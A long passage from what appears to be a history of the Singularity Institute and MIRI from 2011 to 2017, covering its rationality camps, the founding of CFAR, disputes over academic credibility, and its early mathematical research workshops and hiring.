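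*The first four days* (2011), a participant's diary of the start of the camp, describes sharing a house with ten other bright, interesting people and enjoying their company far more than the lessons. For rejection therapy, the diarist asked strangers to swap T-shirts and asked for free ice cream in at least three ice cream shops. He found this fun, but it didn't seem useful. Participants also tried to hold eye contact for 15 minutes. Salamon's sessions were closer to the subject of the camp. In one game, players guessed the answer to an obscure trivia question, shared their reasons and guessed again, to learn how much other people's information should change their guesses. The diarist found that he wasn't changing his enough. Nobody kept proper records of the guesses, although two guesses and a true answer for each player are about the easiest data a rationality class could collect. Without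 such records, it is hard to see how the organisers could have run their A/B tests.

The diarist had already read all of LessWrong and admitted that the first lessons might not offer much to such a reader. Salamon replied under the post that she welcomed criticism, because the institute was running the camp "mostly to learn how to run such programs", but she recommended trying the exercises wholeheartedly first and judging them separately. She thought people find it hard to change how they think while they are wondering whether the course is silly. This was sensible advice for students, but it had a drawback for the institute, since participants who set out to believe in an exercise are poor judges of whether it worked.

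### The minicamp and the problem of measuring it

The house rented for the boot camp came with a free week at the start, which Salamon used for a shorter course in Berkeley from 28 May to 4 June. The Singularity Institute's *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk* drew 112 applications, and the organisers admitted 25 people. Some applicants complained that the institute had failed to reply to them before. One had applied for a fellowship, heard nothing and spent months finding out that the institute did not need him, and now he had heard nothing about the boot camp. Salamon, who had earlier encouraged timid people to apply, apologised for not having told fellowship applicants that they had been rejected.

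The week was planned as 16 sessions of three hours each. Eight were on rationality, such as making rough numerical estimates and applying Bayes' theorem to daily life. Five covered what the organisers called social effectiveness, including body language, fashion and social courage, with trips to clothing shops. Only three dealt with existential risk. The institute justified the expense by its need for people who could do research, pay for it or influence events. A donor asked how graduates would actually reduce the risks, and another reader said that people who had benefited from the camp were far more likely to donate for the rest of their lives. Someone else was uncomfortable with holding a camp to raise money.

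On the last day the participants rated the week from zero to ten:

| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Are you glad you came? | 10 | 9.3 |
| Will your life go significantly differently because you came? | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| Has your epistemic rationality (the accuracy of your beliefs) improved? | 7 | 6.9 |
| Have you gained social skills? | 7.5 | 7.2 |

Readers were not satisfied, and one suspected that the participants had mistaken being around impressive people for becoming impressive themselves. Salamon answered that the participants and a comparison group had filled in a long questionnaire about income, happiness and relationships, and would do so again after a year. The comparison group were applicants who had passed the first round of selection but failed the last, so a reader objected that any difference a year later might only show that the institute was good at picking people.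 Salamon agreed. The organisers had considered choosing at random but had preferred to admit the 25 people they most wanted, which helped recruitment but weakened the experiment.

One participant listed what he had gained in the first few months. He had used numerical estimates in deciding to graduate early, was earning more, had saved over $1,000 by negotiating, and had more success with women, but he listed nothing about AI. He had also just donated to the institute in honour of Luke Muehlhauser, who taught the social sessions. In the spring of 2012 an organiser advertising the next camps conceded that quoting testimonials and survey scores might have misled readers, and said that proof the camps changed lives was something "we may or may not ever manage".

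The camp's most valuable recruit may have been Muehlhauser, one of its instructors. Salamon credited him with making the minicamp possible, and in the summer of 2011 she and Yudkowsky asked LessWrong readers for money to pay him. He joined the staff and was running the institute by 2012. He was an able organiser and a prolific writer, with the range of skills Salamon had been advertising for since 2009.

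### The Center for Applied Rationality

By late 2011, four people, including Yudkowsky, were working on a permanent curriculum. In 2012 the institute offered three courses, two lasting three days and one lasting eight. *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* lists Yudkowsky, Salamon, Muehlhauser, the writer Julia Galef and the mathematician Andrew Critch among the instructors. The title no longer mentioned existential risk. Participants could talk to the institute's staff about "optimal philanthropy", but the organisers called this entirely optional.

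That year Salamon, Galef, Critch and Michael Smith founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) as a separate organisation to take over the courses, and the institute provided its initial funding. CFAR aimed to turn research on how people reason into techniques they could use at work and at home, which Smith later described as "trying to invent parkour for the mind". It charged for its workshops and found most of its customers through LessWrong or by word of mouth, often at technology companies.

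The split let CFAR teach people with no interest in AI, much as Yudkowsky had envisaged in proposing that different causes share the work of teaching rationality. The institute no longer had to justify spending a research charity's money on fashion advice. But once the courses had to cover their costs, CFAR had good reason to look for people who could afford them, and few of those people were likely to be students with a talent for mathematical logic.

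In November 2012, kf told Hacker News readers about a CFAR workshop for people who ran businesses (*Rationality for Entrepreneurs*, 2012). Hacker News is a forum popular with programmers and company founders. Someone who had attended the course in July replied that it had probably been the most useful week of his life for learning to be more productive, and that a class of Salamon's had led him to change the direction of one of his companies.

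Critics also worried about scale. One argued that teaching 20 people a month would never spread these skills through medicine, government or education, however good the workshops were. Another answered that CFAR could hire more instructors, provided the course did not depend on a few exceptional teachers. But Salamon had already told the boot camp's diarist that rationality was in some ways easier to learn than to teach, and that it was hard to find exercises that would by themselves improve people's thinking.

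## Blog posts or journal papers: the dispute over credibility, 2010–2016

In August 2010, the week of the Singularity Summit, a graduate student in pure mathematics argued on LessWrong that donating to the Singularity Institute probably did more harm than good. In *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, multifoliaterose (2010) shared the institute's concern about existential risk and wanted more able people to work on it. In his view, the staff talked about themselves in ways that drove such people away.

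### The harm a grand claim could do

multifoliaterose began with how people judge a speaker. Scott Alexander had compared the mind to LessWrong's voting system, which adds or takes away points for everything it meets. A listener who hears a claim he cannot believe takes points off the claim, and also off whatever cause the speaker represents. If the cause is reducing existential risk, the listener may end up less willing to think about it than he was before. This can happen even if the claim is true, because he can only judge it on what he is able to check.

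The damage is worse when people suspect that a speaker is after status he hasn't earned. It also spreads to people who have never heard the speaker, since they don't want colleagues to associate them with ideas those colleagues laugh at.

The main example was Yudkowsky's remark about what would happen if a meteorite hit him. Michael Vassar, the institute's president, would take responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety". Marcello Herreshoff, Yudkowsky's former summer colleague, would have the task of recognising another Eliezer Yudkowsky if one turned up. Yudkowsky said he knew of nobody else who could do that. A listener could easily take him to mean that his work mattered more than almost anybody else's.

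multifoliaterose concluded that Yudkowsky had increased existential risk by talking like this, and that donors should hold back their money until the institute required its staff to be more careful. Carl Shulman, who worked there, had granted that it had done some damage of this kind, but he thought its overall effect was good. multifoliaterose answered that a conditional promise of money would be the better strategy even if Shulman was right. He had also written to Vassar, and understood him to believe that anyone who lost interest because of such remarks was too irrational to be of much use. He did not accept this, and invited Vassar to correct him in public if he had misunderstood.

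The evidence for this was thin, since it came from the student's own acquaintances. Most of the clever people he knew who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find his claims credible. Putting such people off was also a serious loss only if many of them would otherwise have taken up the subject. If one able mathematician in 500 would have come to existential risk unprompted, and Yudkowsky's remarks put off a hundred able mathematicians, the expected loss was a fifth of a researcher, which the blog could have made up for by winning over a single reader.

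In 2010 there was little sign that greater credibility would lead people to take existential risk seriously. A former visiting fellow pointed out that the astronomer Martin Rees and the judge Richard Posner had both published books on catastrophic risks without much apparent effect, though both were far better placed than the institute to get a hearing. Multifoliaterose had come to think seriously about existential risk despite Yudkowsky's stranger claims, though they had slowed him down.

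He soon had doubts about his own approach. In a follow-up, *The Importance of Self-Doubt*, he invited the staff to respond before he judged whether donating to the institute was the most cost-effective way to reduce existential risk. By October, in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, he called his series of posts a failure in one sense, though he had made them in good faith. In February 2014 he added a note to the original post saying that it rested on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the institute. He still thought the concerns were legitimate, but they mattered less than he had believed and no longer applied to MIRI.

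### How LessWrong answered

Yudkowsky replied that he would "rather have a few really good rationalists as allies" than many mediocre ones who found the subject cool and did nothing about it. He said he was concerned with the top 5% of the audience, but still cared how fast the ideas spread because that determined how many people were in the 5%.

His reply works if the best people are harder to put off than the rest. If 10,000 people hear an argument, the top 5% are 500 people. If strange remarks drive away 6,000 listeners regardless of ability, only 200 of those 500 remain. If they drive away only the mediocre, all 500 stay. multifoliaterose thought the truth was closer to the first case, in which people leave regardless of ability. Most people he knew who were as clever as him were much less open to odd ideas. He attributed this to conformity, which he considered very high even among very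 smart people. Purely as an illustration, he guessed that a person might currently have to be in the most nonconformist 1% of the population to take up existential risk, and that better public relations could widen this to 5%.

Another reader asked how much of the institute's money came from people Yudkowsky would call mediocre. Nobody gave a figure, but a year later Muehlhauser estimated that the Harry Potter story alone had brought in a fifth to a quarter of the money from the 2011 summer fundraising drive. The institute depended on donations from a popular audience, so it could not really think only of the top 5%.

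Some readers defended plain speaking. One had watched Yudkowsky in online video debates and used to worry that he would back away from his odder beliefs. Yudkowsky answered every challenge directly, and the reader came to look forward to his answers. He thought people despise speakers who water down their beliefs, as they despise politicians, and that the institute would lose supporters without gaining new ones if it did the same. But multifoliaterose had asked only for restraint, and a scientist can leave a claim about his own importance unspoken without lying. Multifoliaterose noted elsewhere that organisations often disclose such things only when someone asks.

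Another reader first saw the institute's name on the *About* page of Overcoming Bias, which listed it as Yudkowsky's employer. The posts on rationality had convinced him that Yudkowsky knew how to think, so his claims about AI deserved a hearing. He did not see why other clever people could not "just read the darn sequences". His case is good evidence that the indirect route worked for some people as Yudkowsky intended. But a sceptic had to read hundreds of posts before he had grounds for trusting their writer. Another commenter suspected that people accept strange ideas more readily when they find them for themselves, because accepting a friend's recommendation means admitting that the friend saw something first.

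A newcomer thought the post understated the problem. By his own account, he should have been exceptionally easy to win over, because he had the right intellectual background and little respect for academic credentials, and the writings of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson had persuaded him that the risks deserved more attention. Yet he kept finding things on the site that alarmed him. The worst was the recent treatment of Roko by Yudkowsky, who had banned Roko's thought experiment. The newcomer wrote that a stranger who read about the episode would reasonably suspect a cult. A long-standing reader agreed and had lowered his estimate of the institute's chances of success.

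Readers then tested the site against published checklists for identifying cults. One found that it met most of the criteria on two lists. Another went through the same lists, counted between four and ten matches, only one of them strong, and concluded that the site was probably not a cult. A third, who ran a professional team in the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, found that his own team met nearly all the criteria. The checklists were evidently of little use, but having supporters work through them in public did not help a charity that hoped to recruit professional scientists.

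The most useful criticism came from SarahC, who said that the institute's public relations were bad because its work was too isolated. She asked how anyone could predict that a technology nobody had built was likely to arrive, and whether the method had worked before. She also thought that an organisation worried about AI should be in close touch with AI researchers in computer science departments. People who study epidemics have to satisfy reviewers and win government grants, she wrote, so their public relations are "better by necessity". Someone replied that the case for AI risk didn't depend on one forecast, because several different technologies would each be dangerous in the hands of a much smarter agent. That reply partly answers her question about prediction but doesn't address the institute's isolation from AI researchers.

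Outsiders also had difficulty deciding whom to believe. One reader asked what a politician or a billionaire should do if hundreds of AI experts told him that their research was safe and the institute told him that the experts were wrong. Another reader advised anyone unable to judge the arguments to "level up first". A busy donor will not do that, and relies on signs such as a university post or a published paper. The same discussion showed how hard it is to judge credibility without such signs. When someone cited Ben Goertzel's disagreement with Yudkowsky, another reader dismissed it because Goertzel believed in psychic phenomena, and the participants then argued at length about parapsychology.

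A few readers thought the institute's organisational habits mattered more than its manners. The former fellow conceded that the public still saw the institute and Yudkowsky as nearly the same thing. Someone who had answered one of its appeals told him that its haphazard replies to volunteers did more damage than Yudkowsky's personality, and the fellow agreed that the institute had long communicated poorly with supporters.

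### The plan of August 2011

A year later the Singularity Institute published its strategic plan, after more than a hundred hours of work by Muehlhauser and dozens by others. The plan put "public-facing research" first among the priorities for 2011–2012. The institute expected papers to advance its mission directly and make it more credible, which would help it raise money and work with "the most talented researchers". The plan was close to what SarahC had recommended, although the institute had also faced pressure from other sources, including Karnofsky's interviews earlier that year.

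The plan named six publications from the previous ten years. Three dated from 2009 or 2010, so output was rising, but it was small for a research organisation. The first task was now to state the open problems clearly. The next was to find people who could solve them, by visiting universities and mathematics contests and asking professors to mention the institute's ideas to large classes.

How much of this the institute could do depended on money. If donations stayed level, it would add between four and eight research associates, who were outside collaborators. With another $500,000 a year, which would have roughly doubled its budget, it would do the following:

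- hire two more full-time researchers
- invite tenured professors to spend their sabbaticals with it
- offer large prizes for solutions
- hold workshops, perhaps with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute
- run a two-week summer programme for students who had qualified for the American olympiad training camps or finished in the top 50 of the Putnam, a university mathematics contest

The summer programme was the plan's most direct attempt to reach the people Yudkowsky had been describing since 2009, but the institute delayed it for lack of money.

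The institute's plan now listed LessWrong under resources. The institute meant to "cultivate" the site to recruit supporters, keep it active with new posts, and use it to solve problems collaboratively, as its readers had done with decision theory. The plan called the wider community a critical source of money and talent. Yudkowsky had once described creating rationalists as the job he had to do before anything else. Five years after he started blogging, the institute planned to hand rationality training to a new organisation, the future CFAR, so that its own staff could concentrate on Friendly AI.

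Readers' comments were mostly friendly. A donor put off by the interviews with GiveWell sent another $500 after reading the plan. Someone asked why the institute was dropping the training but keeping the Summit, and Muehlhauser said the Summit might go too, as it did the following year. The same reader doubted the value of large prizes. He thought mathematicians cared less about cash than about a "delicious open problem" and the reputation gained by solving it, so the institute should first state its problems formally and publicise them. Muehlhauser agreed and was already working on it. Another reader replied that stating the problems formally was by far the hardest part, which fits Yudkowsky's own guess that finding the right theorem was nearly all of the difficulty.

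### "Essentially no academics"

In November 2011 Muehlhauser, the new executive director, invited questions from LessWrong. A user called quartz asked how he would address the institute's "perceived and actual lack of rigor". The user wrote that essentially no academics believed the institute was doing high-quality research, which would make it hard to find recruits through professors. Yudkowsky had just told the 2011 Summit that most of what is needed for Friendly AI is a rigorous understanding of general AI. If so, quartz argued, machine learning researchers should be able to recognise good work on it, and they were not doing so.

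The economist James Miller replied at once that he was an academic and did believe it. When quartz asked which research he had in mind, he named Yudkowsky's writings and two papers by Shulman, one of them written with Bostrom. Shulman gave a longer list. David Chalmers had called the work on decision theory a major advance, but was frustrated that the institute had not explained it to the specialists. Bostrom and Steve Omohundro had found the institute's work helpful in their own, and a philosopher at Purdue had named *Creating Friendly AI* as one of three inspirations for his dissertation. Shulman admitted that these people were a minority and that no one on the institute's staff had a doctorate.

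Most of them were philosophers, but quartz had asked about machine learning researchers. Shulman blamed recruitment and secrecy. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had done a disproportionate share of the technical work, and Yudkowsky had spent several years on the blogs and his book, partly to attract a bigger team. He was also reluctant to release anything that might help someone build a general AI.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer and regular contributor, observed that this investment had apparently not yet produced one full-time Friendly AI researcher for the institute. Shulman said that more and more talented mathematicians and computer scientists were showing interest, some of them taking doctorates in AI, but the institute had no core team or research programme for them to join. A promising student who looked for its papers found little about the work he would do there.

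Dai drew another argument for openness from his own field, cryptography. Cryptographers often prove a system secure and later discover that the proof was wrong or used a faulty definition of security. They were still making such mistakes after decades of public work. He expected proofs that an AI was Friendly to be harder to get right, without decades to refine them. On this view, outside criticism is part of the safety work, and a small private team, however gifted, is likely to miss errors in its own definitions.

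Muehlhauser answered quartz in a video in December. lukeprog (2011), in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, is the transcript, under his username. He said that the same worry had been his own main concern when he first came across the institute. In March 2011 he had argued that it should publish in mainstream journals, because some donors would take it more seriously, it would look more credible, it could answer common questions once instead of repeatedly, and researchers would understand its problems better in a familiar style. A month later he moved to California and changed his mind, for these reasons:

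1. More people read Yudkowsky's posts, or the drafts on Bostrom's website, than read the journals.
2. Much of the labour comes after the ideas are on paper, in dozens of hours of adjustment for editors.
3. Reviewers have their own biases and dislike subjects that sound weird.
4. Publication takes between four months and two years.

He said that the institute had 30 to 40 papers "just waiting to be written" and that the thinking for them was finished. If each took an extra 50 hours to get through a journal, 35 papers would need 1,750 hours, or about a year of one person's time. That was a lot for a tiny staff, but it was less than the institute was spending on residential fellowships, and the papers would have given future recruits something to read.

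Muehlhauser turned to the Polymath Project as a model of faster work. In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers put an unsolved problem on his blog and invited anybody to help. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote 800 comments and solved both the problem and a harder one that included it. Muehlhauser thought that LessWrong's readers had done something similar, if slower, with Yudkowsky's open problems in decision theory. But Gowers had started with a precise mathematical statement, and everyone could see whether a suggestion worked, while readers who tried to help with Friendly AI first had to decide what the problem was. Gowers's reputation as a Fields medallist also helped bring in another medallist within hours.

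Several commenters felt that he had missed the point. bryjnar wanted to know what progress the institute had made on the hard problems, and thought that submitting work to a journal would improve the work. Muehlhauser replied "I couldn't agree more", and said that he talked about publishing almost non-stop inside the institute. He was writing survey papers first because nobody had yet set out even the basics clearly. Another reader predicted that the institute would regard most real progress as too dangerous to release. bryjnar pointed out that outsiders can't distinguish an organisation that keeps its evidence secret from one that has none. Muehlhauser replied that plenty of the research was safe to publish.

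The staff had taken to writing "at Singularity Institute", without "the", and the new strategic plan also left the word out. A commenter, komponisto, complained that this made it sound like a fly-by-night company and was 2:1 evidence that it was a scam. Other commenters argued heatedly over whether this mattered, but nobody disputed that strangers judge an organisation in the first few seconds.

Muehlhauser was more cautious about strategy. When Dai urged him to publish the reasoning behind the institute's decisions, he said that he learned more from an hour each with Bostrom and Paul Christiano, a young researcher, than he would from spending four hours on an essay for casual readers. He also feared being penalized for sounding crazy. The cartoonist Scott Adams had found that readers who liked nine of his blog posts would give up his comic strip over a tenth they disliked. Muehlhauser, the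 institute's director, was now using multifoliaterose's argument as a reason for saying less.

### The route through universities

Yudkowsky had dismissed the demand for journal papers as a status game in 2009, but others who shared his concern had been willing to work within academia. Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, where salaried academics studied much the same dangers. They could still take up strange questions, and in the 2011 discussion someone described them sitting round a whiteboard to talk about odd ideas for keeping an AI in a box. Muehlhauser conceded that they could do this openly at less risk to their reputation than his own colleagues. Philosophers and officials who would ignore a Californian charity could deal normally with an Oxford research centre.

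The two institutes also began to spend their time differently. In *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), published by Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that Karnofsky helped to found, one of Yudkowsky's colleagues explained that MIRI had turned from strategy to technical research at the start of that year. He thought somebody had to start making technical progress and nobody else would. That left the broad argument about why AI might be dangerous largely to Bostrom.

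Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out with Oxford University Press in 2014. It argues that a machine far more intelligent than people might pursue goals its makers never intended, and that they would struggle to correct it afterwards. Readers of the Sequences already knew these ideas, and Bostrom discusses Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition at some length. But he wrote like a philosopher who expects objections, and he had the backing of a university press. Elon Musk publicly recommended the book within weeks, and Bill Gates did so later. It was also much quicker to read than the Sequences, and a busy executive could finish it in a few evenings.

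The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others founded in 2014, went directly to AI researchers. In January 2015 it held a private conference in Puerto Rico for leading researchers from universities and companies and people worried about long-term risk. The organisers excluded journalists so that scientists could discuss the subject without appearing in sensational stories about killer robots. They also released an open letter calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial. Signatories included Demis Hassabis, the textbook author Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI research.

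The letter was much milder than anything the Singularity Institute had published. A person could sign it without believing in an intelligence explosion or accepting that any one group was doing the world's most important work. This made signatures easier to get but less informative. LeCun, for example, signed it and went on to be a prominent sceptic of the danger that most concerned Yudkowsky. Still, the research agenda that accompanied the letter cited several of MIRI's technical papers. Muehlhauser had pushed for such papers, and they were now in a form that other scientists could cite.

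In 2016 Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. He had written the standard textbook on AI with Peter Norvig, and his centre could give students a doctorate, a well-known supervisor and a normal academic career. Shulman's talented students of 2011 had found no team to join, but Russell could now offer people like them a place, whether or not they had read LessWrong.

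### What each route could do

Blogging let Yudkowsky publish an argument on the day he wrote it, but blog posts were slow to reach specialists. Timeless decision theory appeared on LessWrong in 2009, and two years later Chalmers was still complaining that his colleagues hadn't heard about it, so a journal's delay of up to two years looks like less of a disadvantage.

Yudkowsky also had more freedom. He could write about evolution one day and the goals of a superintelligence the next, without asking whether the topic would help his career. Few academics would have risked that in 2006, and Bostrom's institute was unusual in allowing it. By 2015 the advantage had shrunk, because scientists could apply for grants to study the same questions.

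Blog comments compared better with journal review in quality than the institute's critics implied. LessWrong's commenters sometimes found real errors, and one had solved a problem that Yudkowsky could not. But they chose what to examine, and many had come because they admired Yudkowsky. Journal reviewers have no obligation to the writer and can insist that he define his terms. Neither group could test the central claim because, as Muehlhauser put it, nobody can try an intelligence explosion to see how it turns out.

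The universities had far better access to AI researchers than the rationalist community did. Norvig and Hassabis had spoken at the Summits about their own work, whereas in Puerto Rico their peers discussed safety with one another and signed a common statement. The larger donations also went to the academic side. Soon after the conference, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants, about twenty times the Singularity Institute's 2011 budget. Open Philanthropy gave over $5 million to Russell's centre. LessWrong's readers had given much smaller sums, but years earlier, when hardly anyone else would.

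The two groups had always overlapped. Bostrom joined the institute's advisory board in 2004, and his centre sponsored the blog on which Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences. The institute's most respectable early publication, Yudkowsky's 2008 essay on AI as a factor in global risk, appeared in a book that Bostrom edited. Tallinn and Tegmark both spoke at the 2011 Summit. Andrew Critch, who helped found CFAR, later worked at Russell's centre, and MIRI received one of the grants funded by Musk's gift.

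The success of the academic route does not prove that the blogs were a mistake, because some of its ideas and people came through them. It is harder to say how much credit the blogs deserve. *Rationality, EA and being a movement*, an EA Forum post, reports a conversation in which two people claimed that Yudkowsky had influenced Bostrom's book more than effective altruism had. That comparison shows little, since Bostrom was writing about superintelligence in the 1990s, before effective altruism existed. The same two people argued that most progress in AI safety had not come from anything like a mass movement. If they were right, Yudkowsky's influence on Bostrom is poor evidence for his strategy of teaching a large public. The two men had known each other's work since well before Overcoming Bias, and Yudkowsky could have kept writing to Bostrom without an audience of a hundred thousand visitors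 a month.

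## MIRI's research workshops and the team they produced, 2012–2020

By December 2012 the Singularity Institute had sold its conference and passed its rationality courses to CFAR. At the end of January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2013). With advice from more than 20 outsiders, Muehlhauser and his colleagues also decided to spend less effort on reaching the public and to concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

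*MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (MIRI, 2013) gave two reasons for cutting back on outreach. The staff were no longer sure that more of it would do much good, and the Future of Humanity Institute and a new centre at Cambridge, which had more prestige than MIRI, were also taking up the subject in public. Muehlhauser estimated that outreach such as the Summits and the Sequences had taken most of the institute's effort since 2006, and he now thought MIRI had built enough of a movement to turn to research.

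MIRI called a problem in Friendly AI mathematical if somebody could write it down for others to work on, and philosophical if nobody could yet state it precisely. One philosophical problem was what humanity would want if it knew more. The staff hoped to turn the philosophical problems into mathematical ones eventually, but began with those they could already state. A mathematician can understand a precise problem quickly and may work on it for pleasure, whether or not he thinks it matters to humanity.

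This weakened part of the case for teaching rationality. Yudkowsky had argued that people needed lessons in judgement before they could see why AI research was worth their time, but a logician who enjoys puzzles about self-reference does not need to learn about scope insensitivity to take an interest. MIRI had some early encouragement when Timothy Gowers, the founder of the Polymath Project, read and commented on a draft within hours of MIRI posting it on its blog.

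### Four people and a version of the liar paradox

The draft came out of a meeting that the institute held from 11 to 18 November 2012 and later called its first research workshop. MIRI (2013) names the participants as Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano from the University of California, Berkeley, and two Google employees, Mihály Bárász and Marcello Herreshoff. Herreshoff had previously worked with Yudkowsky during the summer.

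They were working on the obstacle that Yudkowsky had described to Baez. Löb's theorem stops an AI from proving that its successor's reasoning is sound if the successor reasons by the same rules. The AI can prove this only for a successor that uses a weaker mathematical system than its own. Each rewrite might make the program faster and better designed, but would also weaken the mathematical system it reasons in.

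A related result, Tarski's theorem of 1936, shows that a formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, one could write "This sentence is not true" in it, which would be true if false and false if true.

Christiano's idea was to replace truth with probability. A system would assign a probability to every sentence, including sentences about the probabilities it assigns. The paradox seems to return with the sentence "The system gives this sentence a probability below 30%", which has no stable probability if the system has exact access to its own probabilities. Any probability below 30% makes the sentence true, so the system should raise it to 100%. Any probability of 30% or more makes the sentence false, so the system should lower it to zero.

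The system can avoid this problem if it knows its own probabilities to any desired precision, but never exactly. Let P(φ) be the probability that the system gives to a sentence φ. If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1, so the system is certain of any range that strictly contains the probability. It can now give exactly 30% to the troublesome sentence, which claims that its own probability is below 30%. The system is certain that this probability lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, and it thinks there is a 30% chance that it is slightly below 30%. Since that is what the sentence claims, 30% is the right probability for it.

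Christiano arrived with this idea, and the four spent the week proving that one version after another failed. A day after the meeting was due to end, they found one that worked. Their proof uses a fixed-point theorem to show that some assignment of probabilities obeys the rule for every sentence at once, but it does not show how to compute one. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

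When Yudkowsky announced the draft on LessWrong, a reader pointed out that its main theorem was trivial as printed. Christiano found that the statement lacked a single mark, which the proof did not need, and corrected it. Gary Drescher, who came to a workshop that September, then asked whether an agent could make decisions with such probabilities. He described a choice between a sure payoff of 5 and a 90% chance of 10, in which an agent could obey the new rule and still be certain it would take the 5. Benya Fallenstein, another reader, had run into similar problems and thought the rule was too weak for making decisions.

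Yudkowsky agreed that the obstacle to self-rewriting AI remained. But the institute now had a result that professional mathematicians could check and found interesting, which it had lacked in 2011. One LessWrong reader had never expected the institute to produce anything scientifically noteworthy and hoped this was the start of a trend.

### What happened at a workshop

MIRI held five more workshops in 2013, four of which lasted a week. Muehlhauser writes in MIRI's *2013 in Review* that the workshops were meant to find people to hire, show more researchers the open problems, and make progress on those problems. MIRI expected a workshop of four to eight people to cost about $5,000, a third of what the visiting fellowship had cost each month, and it preferred to learn from cheap workshops before hiring anyone.

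The workshops opened with a day or two of tutorials on the problems. MIRI invited some participants, and others applied. When MIRI (2013) announced the September workshop, it asked anyone with a strong mathematical background to apply even if they could not make the dates, so that it could tell them about later workshops long before it announced them publicly. It also published a list of recommended courses for people who lacked that background.

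The April workshop was the longest, at three weeks, though only five of its 12 participants stayed throughout. One group there worked on cooperation between programs that can read each other's source code. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Patrick LaVictoire and his colleagues studied programs that cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will cooperate.

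When two such programs meet, each one's choice depends on the other's. They cooperate because of Löb's theorem, the same theorem that stood in the way of a self-trusting AI. Let P be the statement that both cooperate. If P is provable, each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and so both do. The design of the programs therefore guarantees that if P is provable, P is true. Löb's theorem says that a system that can prove this guarantee can also prove P, so both programs find the proof and cooperate.

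The July workshop, with eight people, made less progress per day. Its main result was that one natural way of letting a program learn mathematical truths from examples can push its probability for some other true statements towards zero. In September, 11 people discussed decision theory, and in November the Future of Humanity Institute hosted a workshop of 11 at Oxford. Baez joined the 13 who met in Berkeley in December, two years after he had interviewed Yudkowsky. Earlier results had taken a long time to reach even draft form, so the December participants wrote up theirs at the workshop. *Results from MIRI's December workshop* lists seven short papers.

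Thirty-five researchers filled the 55 places at the five workshops. Fifteen had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics, and three held university posts of at least assistant professor. Three were women. Almost all were under 30 and had published little. Muehlhauser wanted more experienced people, who would know the related results and how to write for reviewers.

Between June and December MIRI received 227 serious applications. By the end of the year it had judged 60 of them promising and had 47 left to consider, and 23 of the 60 promising applicants had attended a workshop. About half of those 23 had little or no previous contact with MIRI, so the open application form brought in roughly a dozen new people in seven months. That is few compared with LessWrong's 100,000 monthly visitors, but far more than the seed AI programmer page had produced.

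Muehlhauser thought MIRI had produced about as much public research on Friendly AI in 2013 as in the previous 12 years together. From those earlier years, he counted only some philosophical writing and three somewhat technical papers. He said Yudkowsky alone had done far more unpublished work in that time, though outsiders could not check this. One of the new papers, on Löb's obstacle, took about two months of researchers' time. To save time, Yudkowsky then tried writing out his ideas freely in a Facebook group while Bensinger and others turned them into LessWrong posts.

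Muehlhauser had found earlier academic work related to every open problem Yudkowsky described, and concluded that many researchers could contribute without caring about Friendly AI or even hearing of it. But he also thought that those who did care made more progress, because others could work all day on something close to the problem and produce nothing of value to it. The workshops led to less independent work than he had hoped. If he was right that caring helped, a community that cared about AI was still useful for recruitment. However, he was judging value by MIRI's own idea of the problem, which favored people close to MIRI.

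### From guest to employee

At the end of 2013 MIRI had five full-time staff, and Yudkowsky was the only researcher. In March 2014, almost 14 years after MIRI was founded, Muehlhauser told a gathering of supporters that it had hired two workshop participants and that this was the month it started building its Friendly AI team.

Benya Fallenstein, from the University of Bristol, had attended four workshops. She had already written about Löb's obstacle on LessWrong and developed one of the approaches to it that made progress in April 2013. She appears among MIRI's staff at workshops until November 2016.

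Nate Soares is the best example of the strategy working. He decided at 14 to save the world but, by his own account, fumbled around for nine years without coming across the idea of an intelligence explosion. He took degrees in computer science and economics and became a programmer at Google in Seattle. In *The mechanics of my recent productivity*, Soares describes how he read the Sequences, came to terms with their implications, and in August 2013 began donating to MIRI and studying mathematics. He studied for slightly less than 500 hours in 18 weeks while keeping his job, finishing five of the seven textbooks he worked on.

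MIRI invited Nate Soares to the first two days of the December workshop, with the option to stay if things went well. He had worried about making a fool of himself, but he stayed and helped Fallenstein find a result about self-rewriting agents that they called Fallenstein's Monster. He became an unpaid research associate, then a full-time researcher on 1 April 2014, and executive director on 1 June 2015. In his first year he wrote or co-wrote 12 papers.

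Soares had won some regional mathematics contests at school, but "nothing much came of it", and he deliberately chose other subjects at university. The talks at olympiad camps that people had proposed in 2009 would not have reached him. His case supports Yudkowsky's belief that long reading could change what a capable person did with his life. But the Sequences only led him to MIRI, and he showed what he could do through the course list and the two-day trial.

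After the 2013 workshops, MIRI held one in May 2014 for past participants only, to avoid spending days on tutorials. In the summer of 2015 it ran six three-day introductory weekends. A $250,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute, announced in MIRI's *July 2015 Newsletter* (2015), paid for three more workshops and several years of researchers' time.

Sam Eisenstat took the longer route that MIRI intended for most recruits. In February 2015 he organised a one-day meeting under the name MIRIx, which local groups used for their own workshops. In *MIRIxUW workshop report*, he told a LessWrong mailing list that four people had come and discussed papers, mostly one by Christiano (Eisenstat, 2015). He attended an introductory weekend that May, while working at Twitter, and returned in November 2016 and March 2017. MIRI then hired him from Google, where he had worked on building deep learning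 models automatically (MIRI, 2017).

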